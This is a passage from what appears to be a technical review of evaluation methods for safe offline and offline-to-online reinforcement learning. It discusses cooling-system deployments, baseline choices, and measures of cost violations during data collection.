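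It is also hard to know how much of the saving came from the learning method. The policy coordinated several units, while each PID controller responded to its own sensors. Retuning the PID controllers might have achieved part of the saving. The operator would not allow tests of other learning methods in the working rooms, so the researchers built a smaller system with 22 servers and one cooling unit.

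On this testbed, they compared their policy with two controllers (PID and one that plans with a learned linear model), an older reinforcement learning method for cooling, and the offline methods CQL, IQL and FISOR. Each method ran for six hours at each of three server loads, with a stricter limit of 22°C. CQL and the older cooling method saved energy but often let the temperature exceed the limit. The new policy had no violations and, according to the paper, the best energy efficiency at every load.

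Small differences on the testbed may be due to chance. When the researchers trained the policy with 1, 5 and 10 times the default temperature penalty, its energy ratio varied by about 5% with no consistent pattern. At high load, the largest penalty gave the lowest energy use. Repeating each six-hour run would show how much of this variation is random.

### Alternating the controllers

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) ran a learned controller and the existing rule-based one on alternate days, at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Switching repeatedly makes a change in the weather less likely to favour one controller. Over two weeks of strict alternation, each controller also runs once on every day of the week, because a week has an odd number of days.

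The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Unlike the policy in the data centre, it kept learning from new data. It worked as follows:

1. Several neural networks predicted energy use and 24 constrained sensor readings for 100,000 possible actions.
2. The controller discarded an action if a predicted reading, plus a margin for disagreement between the networks, broke its limit.
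3. It usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar margin. Occasionally it explored, with a preference for actions whose energy use was uncertain.
4. The networks retrained every day on all the data so far.

With daily retraining, the trial was in effect a series of one-day deployment rounds. Luo and colleagues tolerated small violations of the sensor limits and adjusted the system by hand when necessary. The savings therefore reflect the work of both the learning system and its engineers, and the trial does not separate the benefit of daily retraining from that of the original offline data.

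Alternating days can also produce a false saving if one day's control affects the next. Suppose two controllers each need 100 units of energy per day, but one lets the building warm up in the evening and leaves 5 units of cooling for the other to do the next morning. The measurements would be 95 and 105, an apparent saving of 9.5%. Ignoring the first few hours after each switch would reduce this error. Longer blocks would also help, but they would leave fewer switches to average over.

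### Who chose the recorded action

On a physical system, the equipment may not carry out the action that the policy chose. At the power plants, operators could ignore a recommendation. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, the building's management system could change an action that failed its safety checks. The data-centre software averaged the policy's latest action with its previous four, so only a fifth of a sudden change took effect immediately.

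These interventions can make a dangerous policy look safe. Suppose the misled policy for the two-setting machine recommends B at every step, but an operator accepts only 10 of the 100 recommendations. The expected cost is then 2 per episode, within the limit of 5, although it would be 20 without the operator.

They also change what a learner can infer from the new data. If the operator accepts B only when the machine sounds normal, and the log does not record the sound, B will look safer than it would be without the operator's check. Recording both the recommended and the executed action would show how often people intervened. Training should use the executed action because it caused the recorded outcome.

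DeepThermal and the data-centre system both allow retraining on new data every few months, but neither paper reports results from a retrained policy. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes two physical systems that continued learning after offline training. One controls acidity in open algae tanks. It learned offline from a PID controller's data and then updated daily, which improved control with less adjustment. The other used Cal-QL to control temperature in an industrial distillation column, training offline on historical data and then fine-tuning online.

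*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) draws on a deployment at a research factory and lists offline learning as future work, to reduce the need for accurate simulators. It describes online learning as feasible there, but only with methods that explore safely and learn from little data.

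## Which baselines and measurements fit which claim

A policy may do well after training on new data for reasons unrelated to the training method. The offline policy may already have been good, or the task may be easy to learn without logged data. An experiment supports a claim about a method only if its baselines rule out such explanations. In the table below, "new episodes" include any that a method uses for tuning.

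| Claim | Data each method may use | Baselines | Deciding measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe when deployed unchanged | The same log; new episodes only for evaluation and a stated amount of tuning | Behaviour policy; BC-Safe; a strong recent offline method | Expected cost of each trained policy at each limit, with a confidence interval |
| Robust to a different log | The same altered log | The same method on the original log; BC-Safe on the altered log | Cost relative to the limit on the worst log |
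| Improved by new data | The same log and number of new episodes, except where a baseline deliberately omits one | Frozen offline policy; offline method retrained on the enlarged log; warm start; safe learner from scratch; safe learner with the log in its buffer | Highest reward within the limit, and the excess cost incurred on the way |
| Better at choosing data | The same log and learner; equal new episodes or equal collection cost | The learner's own unmodified exploration; random exploration; more data from the behaviour policy | Reward and cost of the policy that the same learner obtains from each dataset |
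| Safe over repeated rounds | The same starting log, number of rounds and episodes per round | Reference policy throughout; first policy without updates; the method without its safety mechanism | Share of complete runs in which every round meets the limit |
| Able to follow a changed environment | A log from before the change and equal new episodes after it | Old policy, frozen; a learner using only new data; the same method when nothing changes | Excess cost between the change and the return to the limit |

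The benchmark from Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) tests only deployment, so it suits the claim that a policy is safe when deployed unchanged. The results in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* also test only deployment and suit the same claim. "Online" in the title describes how the method chooses its multiplier, while the data stay fixed.

For claims of robustness to a different log, a behaviour cloning baseline shows whether the test required more than imitating the data. When Sujit and colleagues moved from random to expert data, behaviour cloning averaged 84 over the three robots. Only Decision Transformer, the reward-only forerunner of CDT, scored higher, with 100. A third of the data came from an expert, so a method could do well by imitating only that third.

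Every method in a comparison should also have the same safety filter. *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL* (Cai, Zhang and Wang) describes RLPD-GX, in which a guardian replaces forbidden actions while the learner optimizes for reward. If the baselines had no guardian, a reader could not tell whether a better result came from the guardian or from the learning algorithm. Running an older learner behind the same guardian would separate the two. A random policy behind the guardian would also be a useful check, because if it were as safe as the trained learner, learning would have contributed nothing to safety.

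### Five explanations for an improvement

Suppose a new method trains on a log, collects new episodes and ends with a high reward within the cost limit. Each baseline below tests a different explanation for that result.

| Baseline | What it uses | What follows if it does equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen offline policy | The log | The new episodes made no difference |
| Offline method retrained on the enlarged log | The log and the new method's episodes | The episodes were useful, but updating during collection was not |
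| Warm start | The offline policy and critics, and its own new episodes | Ordinary continued training was enough |
| Safe learner from scratch | Its own new episodes | The log was unnecessary |
| Safe learner with the log in its buffer | The log and its own new episodes | The log was useful, but training a policy on it beforehand was not |

The frozen policy is the easiest baseline to include, and new data does not always improve on it. In the results from Sujit and colleagues, BCQ scored 109 on one Hopper log, but only 43 after a further 500,000 steps of online training. On the same log, IQL rose from 49 to 111. (These averages come from only three to five seeds, so chance may account for part of the changes.)

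The size of the improvement can also mislead if the starting policy was weak. Chen and colleagues used Marvel to fine-tune two offline policies of different quality in BallCircle. The weaker policy's reward rose from 166.0 to 603.9 and the stronger one's from 446.0 to 605.4, although the stronger one ended slightly over the cost limit. The gains were 438 and 159, but the final rewards were almost the same. Reporting both the starting and final scores keeps a method from looking better just because it started from a poor policy.

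Retraining an offline method on the enlarged log separates the value of the new episodes from the value of learning while they arrive. If the retrained policy does as well as the one that learned during collection, an operator could collect all the episodes with one fixed policy and retrain afterwards, provided that the fixed policy would have collected similar data. The comparison works only if both methods train on the same episodes. Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment when they fine-tuned CDT, but they continued its training with a replay buffer instead of retraining it on the episodes that Marvel collected. CDT's reward in BallCircle fell from 521.7 to 468.7, which is weak evidence about how useful Marvel's episodes would have been to it.

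Fine-tuning also adds training updates, so the retrained method should get the same total number. Extra computation is probably not the main reason for most gains. When Sujit and colleagues doubled the number of updates per logged transition, performance stayed about the same and sometimes got worse. A method that trains several critics or a large sequence model could respond differently to extra updates.

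Comparing a new method with a warm start tests whether the method's corrections were necessary, but a poorly chosen multiplier can make the warm start easy to beat. Chen and colleagues improved their warm start by hand-picking the multiplier's initial value, though it still did worse than Marvel. Once they had corrected the critics, a hand-picked multiplier with the ordinary update also controlled cost well in BallCircle. Someone who already knew a good value might therefore not need Marvel's adaptive controller, but finding that value takes trials that use new episodes.

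Comparing against a learner trained from scratch tests whether the logged data helped. The comparison has to include cost during training, because safer training may be the data's only benefit, as in Marvel's BallRun results.

Putting the log in a safe learner's buffer tests whether offline training was necessary, provided that the learner also has RLPD's other components.

Chen and colleagues also tried a baseline that cloned the logged behaviour, estimated the clone's values and started online training from those estimates. It could not keep cost below the limit, even with Marvel's controller, which they attribute to unsafe actions the clone copied from the logs. The logs also included data from a random policy, so cloning all of them was an unpromising start. Cloning with BC-Safe would have been a more informative comparison.

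These baselines require very different numbers of episodes on a physical machine. The frozen policy and the retrained offline method need only evaluation episodes, while the other three each collect their own training data. If the new method used 1,500 episodes, giving each of those three the same number would take another 4,500. An operator who cannot run that many can still run the first two baselines on the machine and test the other three in a simulator, although the simulator might rank them differently.

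### Comparing ways of choosing data

A method that chooses its own data may also include a better learning algorithm. To separate the two, researchers can combine each collection rule with each learner. In this invented example, the numbers are final rewards, and every policy is within the cost limit:

| Collection rule | Old learner | New learner |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 60 | 88 |
| New | 62 | 90 |

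With the learner held fixed, the collection rule adds just 2 points. Comparing only the old system, at 60, with the new one, at 90, would make the rule look more important than it is.

Many rules depend on the current policy or its uncertainty, so the learner can still influence which data the rule collects. A further check is to save each final dataset and train fresh copies of the same learner on it. If the new rule's dataset still produces better policies, the data itself is probably better. If the advantage disappears, it may have depended on the order of the episodes or on how often the learner retrained.

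Every exploration rule should also have access to the same starting states. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the benefit of a wider choice of starting states with the quality of the rule, as in the experiments by Dukkipati and colleagues.

The result can also depend on whether the rules are compared over the same number of episodes or at the same total collection cost. On the two-setting machine, a rule that always uses setting B collects 20 times as many observations of B per episode as a rule limited to five uses, but both collect the same number for a given total cost.

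Equal numbers of episodes make sense if machine time is scarce, and equal collection costs if harm is the main concern. If the cost limit also applies during collection, always using B is unacceptable, however informative it is.

### Whether offline methods need online baselines

There are good arguments both for and against comparing purely offline methods with online learners.

The main objection to ranking offline and online learners together is that the ranking would partly reflect differences in their data. Jackson and colleagues warn that unequal tuning already makes offline scores hard to compare, and an online learner's ability to correct its mistakes is a larger advantage than better tuning.

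An online learner trained from scratch starts at a disadvantage because it has no log, so the number of new episodes can determine which method comes first. In BallCircle, the offline CPQ policy was ahead after 300 episodes because the online learner had about the same reward but a cost of 88.9, more than four times the limit. After 1,500 episodes, the online learner was well ahead on reward and within the limit.

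An online score may also describe an option the intended user does not have. For example, a hospital that will not allow a partly trained policy to treat patients gains little from knowing that such a policy would eventually do better.

The argument for comparing against a learner without the log is strongest when researchers claim that their method adapts to new data. If a fine-tuned policy improves over 1,000 episodes, a learner without the log might have reached the same result in 500, and a comparison with only offline methods would not reveal this. Cao and colleagues motivate FOSP by saying that offline safe methods struggle to generalise safely to unseen scenarios. Testing whether fine-tuning is a good solution requires comparing it with both the frozen policy and a learner that starts in the new scenario without the log.

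An online learner can also show how much reward is available within the cost limit, which a benchmark's normalised reward does not. On the two-setting machine, suppose always using setting A earns 100, the lowest logged reward, and always using setting B earns 200, the highest. The best policy within the limit earns 125, so its normalised reward is 0.25. No algorithm can score higher without breaking the limit, but someone who saw only that score might expect a better algorithm to score much higher. A safe online learner trained until it stopped improving would indicate the highest reward possible within the limit, assuming it did not settle on a worse policy.

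A purely offline method that claims only to be safe when deployed unchanged should not have to outperform an online learner. An online result is still a useful reference, provided it is left out of the ranking. A claim about learning from new data does need the online comparison, because any user who can collect new episodes could also ignore the log and learn only from those episodes.

It is useful to report the break-even point, which is the number of new episodes an online learner needs to match the frozen offline policy within the cost limit. In Chen and colleagues' results, this number varied by task. In BallCircle and BallRun, the learner trained from scratch passed the frozen CPQ policy somewhere between 300 and 1,500 episodes. In CarCircle, it had less than half of CPQ's reward after 1,500 episodes. In CarRun and AntCircle, the frozen policy exceeded the cost limit, so there was no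 safe offline result to match. Averaging over these tasks would hide whether a particular log was worth using.

Finding the break-even point requires a curve rather than a single final score. On the FOSP project page, Cao and colleagues show the fine-tuned methods after 750,000 steps, with dashed lines for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian after 10 million. The caption states this difference, but the dashed lines don't show when the online methods reached those levels or how much cost they incurred on the way. A curve over the amount of data, like the one Sujit and colleagues use, would show the timing, and a plot against total cost, like Marvel's, would show the cost.

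The length of the online run also matters. Chen and colleagues write that Marvel needed only 120,000 interactions in BallCircle, but the final scores in their main table come after 300,000, a fifth of what a standard library gives its online learner. Their own online learner performed similarly to the library's version, but they compared the two only with the shorter run. This is evidence that their code is correct, but it does not show how well the online learner could do with more time. A user would want results both from an equal number of new episodes and from a run long enough for the online learner's performance to level off.

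### Counting the cost of collection

The following example is invented. Three methods each collect 100 new episodes under a cost limit of 20. (Their names have nothing to do with the machine's settings.)

- Method A has a cost of 80 in each of the first 20 episodes, 40 in each of the next 20, and 15 in the rest. Its average cost over the first 40 episodes is 60.
- Method B has a cost of 15 in every episode.
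- Method C has a cost of 200 in one early episode and 15 in all the others.

A simple way to add up the violations is

total excess = Σₖ max(0, cₖ − d),

where cₖ is the cost of new episode k and d is the limit. For method A, this is 20 × 60 + 20 × 20 = 1,600.

| Measurement | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | 300 | 270 | 290 |
| Final cost | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Cost of the worst episode | 80 | 15 | 200 |
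| Episodes above the limit | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Total excess | 1,600 | 0 | 180 |

From best to worst, the methods rank A, C, B by final reward; B, A, C by worst episode; and B, C, A by total excess. All three final policies are within the limit, so a reader who saw only their final scores would choose method A without knowing that it broke the limit 40 times.

Whether the worst episode or the total excess matters more depends on the harm. If cost measures wear on a machine, the total probably does, and method C is preferable to method A. If a cost above 100 breaks the machine, method C is the worst choice. Reporting both measures takes little extra work.

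Whether method A's extra reward justifies its collection cost also depends on what the cost represents. After training, method A earns 30 more reward per episode than method B. If each unit of excess cost were worth one unit of reward, method A would make up the 1,600 after 54 further episodes, ignoring the reward earned during collection. If each were worth five, it would need 267 episodes. This calculation is reasonable for wasted energy but much less so for injuries, which extra reward does not undo.

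Averaging cost over all of training can make method A look safe if the experiment is long enough. Its average over 100 episodes is 33. Another 300 episodes at a cost of 15 would lower the average to 19.5, below the limit, although the first 40 episodes would be just as harmful. Cao and colleagues plot cost regret, which is an average of this kind. Total excess avoids the problem because later safe episodes cannot cancel earlier violations.

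The stability measure from Li and colleagues, which compares the worst reward during fine-tuning with a reference level, can also cover cost. Lower cost is better, so replace reward with −C and the reference level with −d. For the successive policies πₙ, this gives

cost stability = min(0, d − maxₙ C(πₙ)).

Cost stability is zero if every policy meets the limit, and otherwise shows the size of the worst violation. If each episode's cost equals the expected cost of its policy, methods A, B and C have cost stabilities of −60, 0 and −180. Like the worst-episode score, cost stability does not depend on how long a violation lasts, so total excess should be reported with it.

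The reward version uses the better of the offline policy and the log as its reference level. The cost version uses the limit, because the reward rule would penalise a policy for increasing its cost even within the limit. Marvel's cost in BallCircle, for example, rose from 11.0 to 19.8, which the limit allows. An unsafe offline policy still counts against the fine-tuning method. The CPQ policy in CarRun had a cost of 72.0, so its cost stability was −52 before Marvel collected any data. Reporting this initial value separately shows how much of the violation came from offline training.

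When the constraint applies to expected cost, even a policy that meets it can accumulate a large total excess by chance. The best policy for the two-setting machine uses setting B 25 times per episode, so its expected cost is exactly 5. Many episodes still exceed 5 by chance, and the average excess is about 0.78 per episode, or about 78 in total over 100 episodes. Averaging the cost over blocks of ten episodes before calculating the excess would reduce this total to about 25, but could hide a short violation. One solution is to report the total excess of a reference policy whose expected cost is known to be at the limit, which shows how much excess chance alone produces.

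All these measurements require the cost of every new episode, including episodes run during warm-up and tuning. Costs at two checkpoints are not enough. In HalfCheetah, the warm start that Chen and colleagues tested had a cost of 180.5 after 800 updates and 15.4 after 4,000, but these figures do not show how long the violation lasted.

### Repeated rounds and changed environments

To support a claim of safety over repeated rounds, an experiment has to repeat the whole sequence of rounds. If each round has a 95% chance of meeting the limit and the rounds are independent, a sequence of ten has only a 60% chance of meeting it every time. But rounds within a sequence are related, since each policy learns from data that earlier policies collected. Five sequences of ten safe rounds are therefore five independent tests of the complete procedure, not 50. At 95% confidence, the chance that a new sequence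 contains a violation could still be as high as 45%.

Running the reference policy throughout shows whether the limit was difficult to meet. Keeping the first learned policy without updates shows whether the later rounds improved anything. If that policy earns as much reward as the updated ones, the updates added risk without benefit. The new method without its safety mechanism is also an informative baseline, but it should usually run only in a simulator.

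Testing a claim that a method adapts to a changed environment requires a change during the experiment, at a time not given to the methods in advance. As in the earlier example, suppose the cost rate of setting B on the two-setting machine doubles. The old policy, which uses B 25 times per episode, then accumulates a total excess of about 500 across 100 episodes.

A learner that adds the new data to a log with 1,000 old uses of B would recover slowly. Ignoring random variation, its total excess would be about 200, and its cost after 100 episodes would still be about 6, above the limit of 5. A learner that follows the old policy for four episodes and then relies only on the new data would have an excess of about 20.

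Running the same experiment without a change shows the disadvantage of discarding the log, which would look like an excellent strategy if this were the only test. After four episodes, the learner that discards the log has 100 observations of B and a standard error of 0.04. If its estimate is one standard error too low, it will use B about 31 times per episode, for an expected cost of 6.25. A learner that keeps all 1,100 observations has a standard error of about 0.012, so an estimate one standard error too low would raise its expected cost only to about 5.3.
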